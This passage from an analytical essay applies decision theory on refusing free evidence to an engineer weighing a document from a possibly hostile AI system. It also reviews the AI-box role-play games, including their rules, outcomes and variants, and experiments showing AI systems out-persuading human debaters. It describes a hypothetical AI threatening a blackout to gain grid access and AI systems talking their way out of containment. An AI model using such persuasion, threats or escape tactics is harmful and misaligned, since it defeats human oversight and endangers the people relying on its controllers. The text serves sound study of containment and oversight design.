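and this is negative when ε is above 1/7. So if she thinks she is more than about 14% likely to overreact, she should turn down information that is free, true and relevant.

Neth also proves that doubts about how you will update can never make information more valuable to you, and that if you have such doubts, however slight, there is some possible choice in which you do better not to learn. The proof constructs this choice as a bet. If the evidence warrants one probability and you might end up with a higher one, there is a bet that breaks even at a probability between the two, and you would wrongly take it if you ended up with the higher one.

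The engineer's decision is an example. At even chances of honesty, a strong argument warrants a probability of 0.39 that the software is sound, but she might be swayed to 0.63, and the software is worth adopting above 0.50. A much smaller error could also leave her worse off. If she ended up at 0.41 instead of 0.39, she would accept an offer that gains 60 if the software is sound and loses 40 if it isn't, because that offer breaks even at 0.40. At the warranted probability of 0.39, its expected value is −1.0. She might never meet a choice that falls in so narrow a gap by chance, but a persuader that writes the offer as well as the argument can look for one.

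Both results assume that the listener's mistakes are unrelated to which act is really best. Neth makes this assumption to set aside lucky mistakes, such as those of a clairvoyant who updates "wrongly" and is always right. A hostile persuader would violate the assumption in the opposite way, by causing mistakes where they do the most harm.

### How likely you are to be swayed, and what it costs

In the engineer's case the speaker is the honest tester with probability *h*. Otherwise it says "sound" whatever the truth is. The software is sound and the verdict is "sound" with probability 0.3 × (0.8*h* + 1 − *h*), or 0.3 − 0.06*h*. The software is unsound and the verdict is still "sound" with probability 0.7 × (0.2*h* + 1 − *h*), or 0.7 − 0.56*h*. If she adopts whenever she hears "sound", she gains 10 in the first case and loses 10 in the second:

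$$10(0.3 - 0.06h) - 10(0.7 - 0.56h) = 5h - 4$$

A swayed listener gets this even when it is negative. A calibrated listener adopts only when *h* is above 0.8, and otherwise declines and gets 0.

An engineer who might be either should weigh the chance of being swayed against the document's other possible benefits. In the last column of the table, the document also mentions the faulty relay, and repairing it is worth 1 to her no matter who wrote the document.

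| Probability that the speaker is honest | Calibrated listener gains | Swayed listener gains | With the relay, delete if the chance of being swayed is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.0 | +1.0 | never |
| 0.9 | +0.5 | +0.5 | never |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | never |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −3.0 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0 | −4.0 | 0.25 |

These limits are fairly generous, but they depend on the stakes. At *h* = 0.5 she should read unless her chance of being swayed is above two in three. If unsound software would lose her 100 instead of 10, no verdict could justify adopting the software, even one from a speaker she knew to be honest. A calibrated listener would still read the document for the relay. A swayed one would lose 39.3 on average at *h* = 0.5, so she should delete the file if her chance of being swayed is above about one in forty. The argument for refusing is therefore strongest when a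 decision could go very badly, even if the listener trusts herself a good deal.

In the table, honest and hostile speakers are equally able to sway her. At *h* = 0.5, the swayed listener's −1.5 is the average of +1.0 when the speaker is honest and −4.0 when it is hostile. If only the hostile speaker can sway her, she declines the honest one's proposals and loses that gain, so her average falls to −2.0.

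One likely form of the mistake is overestimating the speaker's honesty. If the engineer starts with a 50% probability that the speaker is honest, a strong argument should lower it to about 28%. But if the speaker is frank about small weaknesses and seems to understand her job, she may finish the document 95% sure that the speaker is honest. She would then adopt the software, which would be the right decision if her new estimate were correct.

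Neth's reason for refusing applies only to someone who suspects she may update badly. An engineer who began at *h* = 0.95 and updated perfectly would expect to gain 0.75 by listening. If the speaker's real record justified only 0.5, she would lose 1.5 on average, and she couldn't foresee this from her own beliefs, though her board might. Neth notes that Good pointed out in 1974 that his argument doesn't work when you are deciding whether somebody else should learn more before choosing. A board that puts *h* at 0.5 and knows that its engineer puts it at 0.95 can rationally keep the document from her, even though she is rational too. But the board may be the one that is wrong, in which case the company misses the expected gain of 0.75, and Mill objected to people making such decisions for others.

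Neth thinks his result also explains ordinary habits. Teachers mark papers without names because they might give too much weight to a student's last grade. People refuse to talk to somebody manipulative, even if everything that person says is true, because they suspect they won't respond rationally to facts chosen to move them. This seems right, and it explains why checking each statement in a document for truth is not enough protection.

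Neth's conclusion that we should sometimes stop our ears with wax is stronger than his argument supports in the engineer's case. He makes Ann a sophisticated chooser with no way to bind herself, so she can only learn and then choose freely, or not learn. If she could learn the first toss and hand the betting to a friend who understands coins, the information would again be worth having. Similarly, the engineer could read the document about the relay after the board had taken over the decision about the software. Neth's result gives the engineer a reason to refuse to read it only if she has no such arrangement or expects the document to do harm that the arrangement doesn't cover.

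### Evidence that makes a probability vaguer

Other exceptions to the theorem concern listeners who start without a definite probability. Many philosophers think this can be rational. They say that if you know nothing about a coin, it is more honest to give heads every probability from 0 to 1 than to settle on 0.5. You then have a set of probabilities and update each one separately.

Suppose somebody tosses two coins where you can't see them. The first is fair, and you know nothing about the second. You can bet on the first coin, winning 3 if it landed heads and losing 1 if it landed tails, so the bet has an expected value of +1. Before you decide, an honest onlooker offers to tell you whether the two coins landed the same way.

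If the answer is "the same", the first coin shows heads exactly when the second does, and you have no idea how likely the second is to show heads. If the answer is "different", the first coin shows heads exactly when the second shows tails, and you have no idea how likely that is either. Either answer therefore widens your probability that the first coin shows heads from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1. Statisticians call this *dilation*.

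How much worse off this leaves you depends on how you choose when your probabilities are vague. Under one cautious rule, *gamma-maximin*, you take the option whose worst expected value is highest. After either answer the bet could be worth as little as −1, so you would decline it and get 0. Because you can foresee this, under the rule you should pay anything up to 1 to stop the onlooker from speaking. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, get the same figures from an example with two urns of black and white marbles.

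*When Ignorance is Bliss*, by Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern, shows how large the loss can be. An agent wants to predict whether an event will happen and knows its overall probability. It then observes something whose connection with the event is completely unknown. If it considers every probability consistent with what it knows, the event's probability given the observation could be anything, and its most cautious option is to guess at random. For an event that happens 90% of the time, the agent would be right 90% of the time if it ignored the observation, but only half the time if it guessed.

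Their later work treats the choice as a game against a bookie, who picks the true probabilities from the set. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007) concludes that the right decision depends on what the bookie knows when he picks, and *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) develops the same two games. With the coins, a bookie who must fix the second coin's bias before the toss can't hurt somebody who ignores the onlooker and always bets on heads, because her bet is worth +1 whatever bias he chose. A bookie who picks after hearing the onlooker's answer can choose probabilities that make heads impossible, so she does better to decline. A hostile AI system that sees the company's test results before it writes its document is more like the second bookie, while one that has to submit the document first is more like the first. This is a reason for the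 company to ask for the document before running the tests.

Bradley and Steele blame the gamma-maximin rule, rather than dilation, for the conclusion that it is rational to insist on ignorance. They prefer a rule that excludes an option only if some alternative is better according to every probability in the set. They compare a person with such a set to a committee. For the two coins, imagine one member who is sure that the second coin always lands heads and another who is sure that it always lands tails. Each would like to hear the onlooker, because each knows how to use the answer and would expect 1.5 from it. But they would use it in opposite ways, and neither knows who will get their way. For either member, hearing the answer is therefore worth −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5, depending on what the committee then does, while betting without hearing it is worth 1.

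Neither course is clearly better, so the committee may listen or decline to. Bradley and Steele prove that, under their rule, avoiding free evidence is sometimes permitted but never required. By Good's theorem, somebody who held any one probability in the set and controlled the later choices would do at least as well by learning. The rule always permits those choices, so learning is not definitely worse on any probability in the set. Bradley and Steele accept that a rule for vague probabilities can't do better than this, and they give up the principle that paying to avoid free evidence is always irrational.

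Some decision theorists have taken cases like these as an argument for precise probabilities. Neth quotes Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld, who wrote in 2008 that standard Bayesian theory, with a single prior probability, was the only theory they knew of that never allows people to pay to avoid free data. If Neth is right, even that theory allows it, because a precise Bayesian who doubts her own future judgement will sometimes pay.

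Dilation matters for the engineer because she may have no figure for *h*. Suppose the system is either the honest tester or a saboteur that calls only unsound software "sound" and only sound software "unsound", and she can't put any probability on which it is. If it says "sound", her probability that the software is sound goes from 0.30 to anywhere between 0 and 0.63. If it says "unsound", that probability goes from 0.30 to anywhere between 0.10 and 1. This does her no harm, because under a cautious rule she declines the software in both cases, as she would have done anyway.

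She can lose if she would otherwise have acted. Suppose she thinks a maintenance programme is sound with probability 0.7, and the gains and losses are the same as before, so that going ahead is worth +4. If the system says "sound", her probability ranges from 0 to 0.90, and if it says "unsound", from 0.37 to 1. In both cases the worst expected value of going ahead is below zero, so under the gamma-maximin rule she cancels the programme and loses the expected gain of 4. Either comment stops her without convincing her of anything. An engineer who had settled on *h* = 0.5 would go ahead in both cases, with a probability of 0.61 after "sound" and 0.78 after "unsound".

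So a hostile speaker that wants a company to do nothing can benefit when listeners respond to suspicion with extreme caution. A listener can guard against this and still hear the arguments, either by roughly estimating *h* or by doing whatever she would have done if the system had said nothing.

### Evidence the listener cannot pin down

Ahmed and Salow give a counterexample in which the listener has definite probabilities and never makes a mistake. A clock has one hand and no markings. The hand can point in any of sixty directions, numbered 0 to 59, and at a glance you can judge its position only to within one place. If it points at 53, you learn only that it points at 52, 53 or 54.

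Before you look, somebody offers you two bets at 60 cents each. One pays a dollar if the number is odd, and the other pays a dollar if it is even. You think each is 50% likely to win, so neither is worth buying. Suppose you then look and the hand is at 53. Two of the three positions you can't rule out are even, so you think an even number is 67% likely and buy that bet, which loses. If the hand is at an even number, you buy the bet on odd, which also loses. You therefore know beforehand that you will lose 60 cents if you look before betting.

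You can't correct for the error because you don't know exactly what you have learned. If you knew that your glance had left open only 52, 53 and 54, you could work out that the hand was at 53, since no other position leaves open those three. Good's proof assumes that the things you might learn are mutually exclusive, like the possible answers to a question, but the things you might learn from the clock overlap.

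Critics can object that people always know what their evidence is, or that a glance makes the middle position more likely than its neighbours. Ahmed and Salow say only that the first claim isn't obvious. They answer the second by changing the price of the bets, so that the example still works as long as each neighbour has a probability above a quarter.

The engineer's reading resembles that glance in one way, because after sixty pages she has an overall impression but could not list everything that produced it. But glancing at the clock loses money because the errors always run against the truth, and reading does not cause such errors by itself. A hostile writer could cause them, but Neth's argument already covers most of what such a writer would do, so the clock example adds little for her purposes.

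Their other counterexample involves a dislike of risk that standard theory forbids but many people have. It shows up in a pattern of choices called the Allais paradox, after the economist Maurice Allais. Suppose a fair draw of a number from 1 to 100 settles each gamble. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most people also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The two choices differ only when the number is above 11, which pays nothing under either option in the first choice and $1 million under either option in the second.

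Suppose you have these preferences and can learn for free, before each choice, whether the number is above 11. If it is, both options pay the same. If it isn't, both choices become the same decision, a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million against a certain million, so you will choose the same way in both. So in one of the choices, learning this may lead you to drop the option you preferred at the start. Someone who knew this could charge you a dollar to withhold the information.

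Ahmed and Salow report one defence of such preferences, that there are no cunning bookies who know your preferences and can charge for withholding information. An AI system that has advised somebody for a year might come closer to being such a bookie. Still, this concerns only people who care about risk in this way, and it has no bearing on whether the system's arguments are true.

Ahmed and Salow's replacement for Good's theorem is more useful to the engineer. Their principle, *Conditionality*, is that you should make what you do depend on the true answer to a question whenever you can do so for free. You needn't learn the answer yourself. For example, you could program a computer to place your bet according to a fact that it can detect and you can't. The principle survives both of their counterexamples because you choose beforehand, with the opinions you have now, how your action will depend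 on the answer.

An engineer who followed this method might let the software go live at one substation only if it passes a test she designed, and never open the document. She would benefit from a fact about the software without giving the writer a chance to influence her, which is another way to arrive at the policy of relying on checks. But the method needs a device that responds to the right fact, and while she can build one that responds to an overloaded line, she can't build one that responds to whether the writer is honest.

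### When others know what you have learned

In a game with other players, information can hurt even a perfectly rational person, because the others may behave differently once they know she has it. Good's theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that finding something out doesn't change the facts her choice depends on.

Suppose the power company wants to sell an old, untested transformer that is equally likely to be good or worthless. A good one is worth 6 to the company and 8 to a buyer, so untested it is worth 3 to the company and 4 to the buyer on average. They agree on a price of 3.5, and each gains 0.5. Now suppose the company is offered a free test, and the buyer knows that it has accepted. He reasons that at any price below 6 the company would sell only a worthless transformer. At 6 or more it would sell either kind, but the transformer would still be worth only 4 to him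 on average. He therefore refuses to buy, and the company loses its gain of 0.5. If it could run the test secretly, it would sell a worthless transformer for 3.5 and keep a good one worth 6, for an average of 4.75. The free test hurts the company only because the buyer knows about it.

Free evidence can leave a listener worse off when a hostile AI system is trying to get something from her and knows what has reached her. A threat is the plainest example. Suppose a system can cause a blackout that would cost the company 10, and it threatens to do so unless the engineer gives it access that would cost the company 6. If she reads the message and rightly believes it, her best choice is to give in and lose 6. Although she has updated and chosen correctly, she is worse off than if the system had known from the start that she never reads such messages, because it would then have had no reason to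 threaten her.

Being calibrated doesn't protect the listener here, and neither does discounting the speaker's arguments, because the threat may be honest. A policy of deleting messages can help, as hanging up the telephone does in Schelling's examples, but only if the sender knows about the policy and believes it. Suppose that a sender who doesn't know about it makes the threat, gets no answer and causes the blackout. Then the listener loses less on average by deleting than by reading only if there is more than a 40% chance that the sender knows. If she deletes messages without telling anyone, she is left open to a blackout that she could have prevented for 6.

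## What the AI-box role-plays show

The risk of opening the file depends on how likely the engineer is to be swayed, and so far she has had to guess. Since 2002 a few people have tried to find out by playing the AI-box role-play. The gatekeeper usually decides beforehand not to let the AI out, and the person playing the AI can use only typed messages to change his mind.

### The rules

Yudkowsky wrote suggested rules for the role-play in 2002, after playing the AI twice. He meant them to settle the dispute in his dialogue over whether a gatekeeper can simply keep saying no.

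The AI's player may lie, and may promise or threaten anything inside the story but nothing in the real world. The only real money at stake is a sum agreed beforehand, which the AI's player pays if the gatekeeper doesn't release the AI. The release has to be deliberate, so it doesn't count if the gatekeeper types "You are out" in answer to a trick question or accepts a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape.

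The gatekeeper has to stay in the conversation for an agreed time, normally at least two hours. He can't threaten to destroy the AI if it argues for its freedom, or demand something that can't be role-played. If he asks for a week to think, the AI's player can say that a week has passed. He plays alone, with both the power and the right to release the AI. He can invent friends whose advice the AI must answer, but he can't talk to real ones or insist on a committee. Otherwise he may resist however he likes, including by being illogical, dropping out of character or simply refusing to be convinced.

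The AI's player also decides how every test turns out, so the gatekeeper has no independent way to check the AI's claims. He can't announce that the AI's cure for cancer killed the patients, or that he found something alarming in its source code, unless the AI's player says so. He can still reply that he doesn't care what the tests show.

Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky said he didn't want people to read a transcript and decide it wouldn't have convinced them. When a member of the mailing list objected that the AI's player might lie, even in agreeing to the rules, Yudkowsky answered that the gatekeeper has the final say on whether anyone broke the rules and is the one who has to announce that he let the AI out.

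These rules don't prioritise fairness or entertainment. Yudkowsky pointed out that both sides should have a chance of winning in an ordinary role-playing game, but here, finding that the AI's player had no chance would have been a valid answer to the question.

### The games

Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and against David McFadzean that July, with $20. Both gatekeepers let him out. He hadn't yet written the rules, and the players had agreed only on secrecy and a two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky says he followed what became the rules for the AI anyway, and wishes he had thought of the rules for the gatekeeper earlier. So Russell and McFadzean were free to try some defences that the later rules forbid, though outsiders don't know whether they did.

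He later played three more games, after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could talk his way out. He checked that they could afford to lose the money, won the first of these games and lost the other two. Then he stopped, because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose. The web page with his rules still lists only the original two games, both of which he won.

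The player with the next longest record uses the name Tuxedage, who played the AI in January 2013 and lost. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports two wins later that year, one as gatekeeper and one as the AI against a player called SoundLogic. Tuxedage then played the AI four more times, losing two games and winning two.

Another forum member, lessdazed, planned a series of games as the AI and lost the first. The stake was 50 points of "karma", the forum's measure of reputation, but the players halved it because the ending had depended on details that nobody had settled beforehand.

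The fullest account from a gatekeeper who lost is Datawitch (2024), *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. Datawitch at first saw no point in playing, unable to imagine losing to a person of roughly equal abilities. A housemate, Ra, played the AI. They played by text from separate rooms with no money at stake, and after about four hours Datawitch released the AI.

| AI's player | Gatekeeper | Date or circumstances | Did the AI get out? |
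|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | March 2002, $10 at stake | Yes |
| Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | July 2002, $20 at stake | Yes |
| Yudkowsky | Three others | Later, thousands of dollars at stake | Yes, then no twice |
| lessdazed | Normal_Anomaly | 25 karma points at stake in the end | No |
| Tuxedage | One other | January 2013 | No |
| Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | 2013 | No |
| Tuxedage | SoundLogic | 2013 | Yes |
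| Tuxedage | Two others | September 2013 | No, both times |
| Tuxedage | Two others | By the end of 2013 | Yes, both times |
| Unnamed | Anonymous | The gatekeeper who stalled like a bureaucracy | No |
| Ra | Datawitch | Early 2024, nothing at stake | Yes |

The AI got out in seven of these fifteen games, and Yudkowsky and Tuxedage account for six of the seven.

The table is certainly incomplete. A reader of Tuxedage's post recalled, from what the reader called an extremely fallible memory, a series in which one person played the AI against gatekeepers from outside the usual circle. In that account, all of them let the AI out except a fundamentalist Christian woman, who refused to discuss the matter past a certain point. *The AI Box Experiment*, a discussion that Byzantine Laser began on a game company's forum, mentions another player's success at second hand. Neither account is good enough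 evidence to add to the count.

More AI losses than AI wins probably go unreported. After Datawitch's account appeared, two readers mentioned games they had won as gatekeepers, and one wondered whether people bother to report a win that everybody expected. In 2013 Tuxedage described AI victories as the exception among a great many games.

Suppose people play a hundred games and the AI wins five. If all five losing gatekeepers publish their results but only five of the 95 winning gatekeepers do, a reader will find five wins and five losses. The near-even split in the table is therefore a poor guide to how often the AI wins.

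### The case that the games support refusal

Unreported games matter less when testing the claim that no resolved person could ever give way, because a single genuine case refutes it. Yudkowsky's five games are the best series available because he reported his losses as well as his wins. If resolved gatekeepers gave way only 1% of the time, three or more releases in five games would happen about once in 100,000 series. Treating the five gatekeepers as a random sample, which they weren't, gives a standard 95% interval of about 15% to 95% for the true rate. Even the lower end of that wide range is well above what the people who said "I can always just say no" had in mind.

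People who would refuse to listen to an AI can also point out that humans played every AI in the table. Datawitch adds that the human player has only a few hours, while a real gatekeeper might work an eight-hour shift every day. The player can also win only if the gatekeeper chooses to release them, while a real AI might copy itself to another computer. If people can win release under these conditions, a superhuman persuader should do better. Datawitch also concluded that a human mind is harder to defend than it seems from the inside, and planned to be more careful about ordinary hostile people.

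An AI could escape even if it rarely persuades anyone. If it has a 1% chance of talking its way out of any given conversation, it has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a hundred independent conversations. This holds only if the person in the conversation can release the AI without anyone else's approval, as the rules stipulate.

A gatekeeper could keep the AI in and still be harmed. The one who beat Tuxedage in January 2013 had approached the game as a battle of wits for bragging rights, but afterwards called it emotionally wrecking and didn't expect to play again soon. A rule about conduct, such as the engineer's rule against handing over the switching, would not prevent that kind of harm.

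### Who played, and for what

Yudkowsky said at first that he would play only against people who actually proposed to contain an advanced AI in a box and couldn't imagine it persuading them. That choice makes sense if the aim is to refute those people, but games against them don't show how an average person or a trained guard would do.

The later gatekeepers volunteered, often out of curiosity. SoundLogic could not imagine what argument might work and wanted to find out how it would feel to face one. So many people asked to play Tuxedage that the price rose to $300 a game, plus $450 if the AI got out. The extra charge gives a gatekeeper a reason to resist, but somebody who pays $300 to hear the arguments is unlikely to ignore them. Tuxedage's rules also forbid the gatekeeper to browse the internet during the game or answer "k" to everything, both of which Yudkowsky's rules permit.

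Hal Finney, a member of the 2002 mailing list, asked how committed the first two gatekeepers had been and what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds. He proposed that other people question the gatekeeper in public beforehand and suggest reasons for keeping the AI in. Yudkowsky liked the idea and said he would suggest it next time. In the game against Normal_Anomaly, lessdazed did something similar by collecting statements of intent from would-be gatekeepers, along with their estimates of how well a human and a superintelligence would do against them.

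Every gatekeeper knew that typing the words to let the AI out would not release a real AI. Datawitch was certain before the game that a real superintelligence could get out, so losing did not require giving up any belief about AI. Some gatekeepers who fear AI might prefer to lose because it would warn others, though nobody has shown that any of them acted on that preference.

Larger stakes may have made gatekeepers harder to persuade. Yudkowsky won both games with small stakes and lost two of the three with large ones. The gatekeeper who let him out in the third had decided beforehand to be indifferent to the money, because he wanted to see how Yudkowsky would try to persuade him. He still favoured boxing AI systems afterwards, and thought Yudkowsky couldn't beat anyone with a real motive to win. After Datawitch's account appeared, one reader offered to play gatekeeper, betting up to $100,000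 of his own money against $10,000 of the challenger's. At those stakes, a challenger with a better than one-in-eleven chance of getting out would profit on average, but another reader who considered the offer declined, expecting to lose.

This explanation is plausible, but the games can't confirm it. Yudkowsky thought that his high-stakes opponents weren't sincerely convinced that no AI could persuade them, so the gatekeepers changed along with the stakes, and three games are too few to separate the two effects. A real gatekeeper would also have more at stake than a player, for whom the outcomes are imaginary. Releasing a hostile AI could be a catastrophe, and refusing to release an honest one could mean losing a cure for cancer.

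### What secrecy hides

Without the transcripts, outsiders can't tell a gatekeeper who changed his mind from one who agreed to say that he had. In the discussion that Byzantine Laser started, one participant, writing as a scientist, doubted that the games had happened. Another, who knew some of the players, vouched for their sincerity but wanted somebody to run the experiment properly, without the secrecy, and publish it.

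Yudkowsky has denied bribing anyone or otherwise breaking the spirit of the game. He also went on to play for large stakes and lost, and he would have had little reason to try this if he had staged his early wins. This suggests he was honest, but it doesn't help outsiders understand why the first two gatekeepers gave way.

Publishing everything would also have drawbacks. Datawitch thinks the conversation would have gone differently if the players had expected strangers to read it, and didn't want some of what was said to appear on a public forum. A reader suggested that a trusted third person could read the transcript and answer a few questions, such as whether the AI's player had offered a real bribe. Something similar has happened once, when a reader of Tuxedage's post reported having read the transcript of the game against SoundLogic and confirmed that both players had kept to the rules.

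Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" and leaves readers to decide whether that is better than no evidence.

### The defences that the rules forbid

The rules leave the gatekeeper only his own resolve to withstand the AI, and resolve is the weakest form of binding. He can't refuse to listen, take real time to think, get a second person's consent or run a test that the AI's player doesn't control. When the AI gets out, the result is therefore evidence against relying on resolve alone. We can learn almost nothing from it about an engineer who reads the document after the board has taken over the decision.

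Even modest versions of the missing defences would probably have helped. McFadzean's game ran to about four hours, according to Yudkowsky, because the rules let the AI continue as long as the gatekeeper was willing to listen. Datawitch's game also ran well past the two-hour limit. Both gatekeepers could have stopped at two hours and won. A gatekeeper who had told a friend to unplug the computer at that point would have kept the AI in, at least for that day.

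Some time after the game, a reader asked whether SoundLogic still stood by the decision to let the AI out. SoundLogic no longer did, but thought Tuxedage had induced something more like a phase than a momentary lapse. If that is typical, a compulsory week's delay would defeat many human persuaders. But this is one person's report, and a superhuman persuader may be able to induce a longer phase than a human can in an afternoon.

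Many prisoners would like to talk their way out of prison, but few succeed, because a guard who wanted to help would still have to get the prisoner past other guards. Byzantine Laser suggested containing an AI the same way, with its links to the outside world controlled by people who have little or no contact with it. The comparison supports dividing authority, but prisoners are no more persuasive than their guards, and an AI might be able to persuade everyone in the chain if its words reached them.

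Companies also behave differently from the game, in which one person alone decides whether to let the AI out. Datawitch notes that OpenAI and Google gave their systems internet access within months of launching them. One reader replied that the result still matters because employees read a model's writing before approving its release and may overestimate how hard they are to fool.

### Variants that would test more

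Yudkowsky proposed several variants that would restore some of the missing defences, but said he had no time to run them himself. In one, the AI has to convince all or a majority of a committee. In another, any committee member is able to release the AI alone, but only the committee as a whole has the right to. The AI may talk to any member in secret, and that member may lie to the others about the conversation.

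Suppose that each of three members would give way with probability 0.2, independently of the others. If all three must agree to release the AI, it gets out 0.8% of the time. If any one of them can release it, it gets out 49% of the time, compared with 20% for a single gatekeeper. So adding people protects a company only if each of them can block the release, and it increases the risk if each of them can release the AI alone.

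In another variant, the AI can also win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a gift that contains a means of escape, with a third person as judge. The original rules don't count this, so a gatekeeper can win after granting everything except the formal release. The gatekeeper who stalled like a bureaucracy also gave the AI access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals, and he might well have lost under this variant. This is the more realistic test for the power company, since a hostile system only needs the engineer to take some harmful action, not to say "you are out".

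Yudkowsky later described a harder version in which the gatekeeper can win at any moment by typing "AI DESTROYED". The gatekeeper has told friends that he will do this as soon as the game starts, but the AI's player can send one prepared sentence first. Yudkowsky hadn't played this version. He thought that if the stakes were huge enough to make him play again, he would have a decent chance against someone who believed they could keep a superhuman AI in a box. The gatekeeper he had beaten in the third game said he would bet against Yudkowsky. Another reader thought one sentence might be too short for intelligence to help.

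This version comes closest to testing refusal, which the original rules forbid, but the gatekeeper still reads one sentence. Readers quickly proposed removing even that, for example with a program that answers any text with "AI DESTROYED". One reader observed that such measures come closer and closer to never having built the AI. The proposals show that refusal is easy when listening has no value, and the gatekeeper in the game has nothing real to gain by listening.

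Another reader suggested rewarding the gatekeeper for listening. The AI's player could type as many dollar signs as he liked, and gatekeepers who destroyed the AI would be ranked by how many they had collected. A gatekeeper who released it would lose. Each would then have to decide how long he could safely keep listening. One who destroyed the AI before reading anything would rank last among those who kept it in, much as an engineer who deletes the file keeps control of the grid but still has blackouts.

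## How persuasive AI systems are now

In the role-plays, a person always played the AI. Researchers have since tested real AI systems as persuaders, with control groups and thousands of listeners, and recent systems have beaten champion debaters. But the tests mostly measured how much volunteers' opinions changed during a short conversation, whereas the engineer needs to know whether an AI could get her to hand over a power grid when she has good reason not to.

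### Contests with human experts

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners, and registered their plans for each one before collecting data. In three of them, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The partner was either a person or one of several AI models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the researchers did not tell listeners whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI system about a nonpolitical topic.

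The human persuaders were skilled and had good reason to do well. Some were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 members of the public who competed in a tournament. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

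| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved listeners | Points by which the AI systems beat them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved listeners by about 13 points on average, and by slightly more in the experiment with the coached debaters. Those debaters had practised against the AI that had beaten them, and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but moved listeners only 1 point more than before, which could be chance. The researchers also estimated each person's results separately, and nobody matched the AI average.

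### Why the AI systems won

The coached debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead over them and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across thirteen groups of persuaders, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far listeners' views shifted.

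Whether the claims were true hardly mattered. The number of accurate claims predicted the shift less well than the number of all claims, and listeners who heard a larger share of falsehoods were only slightly more likely to think their partner had made things up. The UK AI Security Institute reports from earlier work that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

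A listener who followed Caplan's rule would give almost no weight to the number of facts, because an AI system can produce dozens for any claim. The listeners in the experiments may have treated a large number of facts as a sign of a strong case. A longer list may also have been more likely to include the one argument a given person found convincing, and the data don't rule this out.

Limiting the length of the system's messages would give the engineer some protection. If she refused the sixty pages and accepted only fifty-word messages, one every minute and a half, the experiments suggest that the system's effect on her would fall by about 4 points out of 14. It would still be as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

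Knowing that she is dealing with an AI might not help her as much as she expects. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some were led to believe their partner was a person and others that it was an AI chatbot, but a language model wrote all the replies. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They tended to think that an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it. However, few people feel strongly about such questions, and being told that a partner is an AI is different from being warned that it may be hostile.

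### Money, and the months afterwards

In the fourth experiment, each listener had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for that charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, about three times as much.

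Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, thinks this result is overstated because people may treat fractions of a pound quite differently from a real donation. The objection is fair, since the most anybody could lose was a pound, but the experiment does show that the AI's effect on stated opinions can carry over to behaviour.

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues ran a follow-up with their participants, which they had not registered in advance. In the three opinion experiments, 2,782 people rated the same proposals again five to ten months after the conversation. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, the researchers offered people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later and found no remaining effect from either the AI or the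 canvassers.

The decay supports making the engineer wait before she can act, but it doesn't show how long she should wait. The researchers measured opinions only immediately and then months later, so most of the effect could have gone within a week or lasted for months. But some changes of mind do last. Linch cites an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction remained two months later. A thirty-day wait might be too short for a change like that. Waiting also can't help someone who has already acted, and the listeners in the donation experiment gave their money straight after the conversation.

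### Older models, larger samples

Tadepalli describes a 2025 meta-analysis, which statistically pooled seven studies from 2023 to 2025 and found AI systems about as persuasive as humans on average. The results differed widely between studies, mostly according to the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. The later contests used newer models in live conversation, whereas the meta-analysis covered weaker systems, often in a less favourable format, so the findings don't contradict each other.

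Simon describes an experiment with more than 42,000 people in the United Kingdom, in which 19 language models argued about several hundred political issues. The models moved opinions by about 10 points on the same kind of scale. Conversations moved opinions 41% to 52% more than a single written message did, depending on the model. Training a model specifically to persuade, and telling it to use many facts, increased its persuasiveness more than using a larger model did.

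Tailoring the argument to a listener's attitudes and demographic group made little difference. This is mildly reassuring about a persuader that picks its errors to suit one engineer, though after a year of answering her questions a system would know much more about her than her age and politics.

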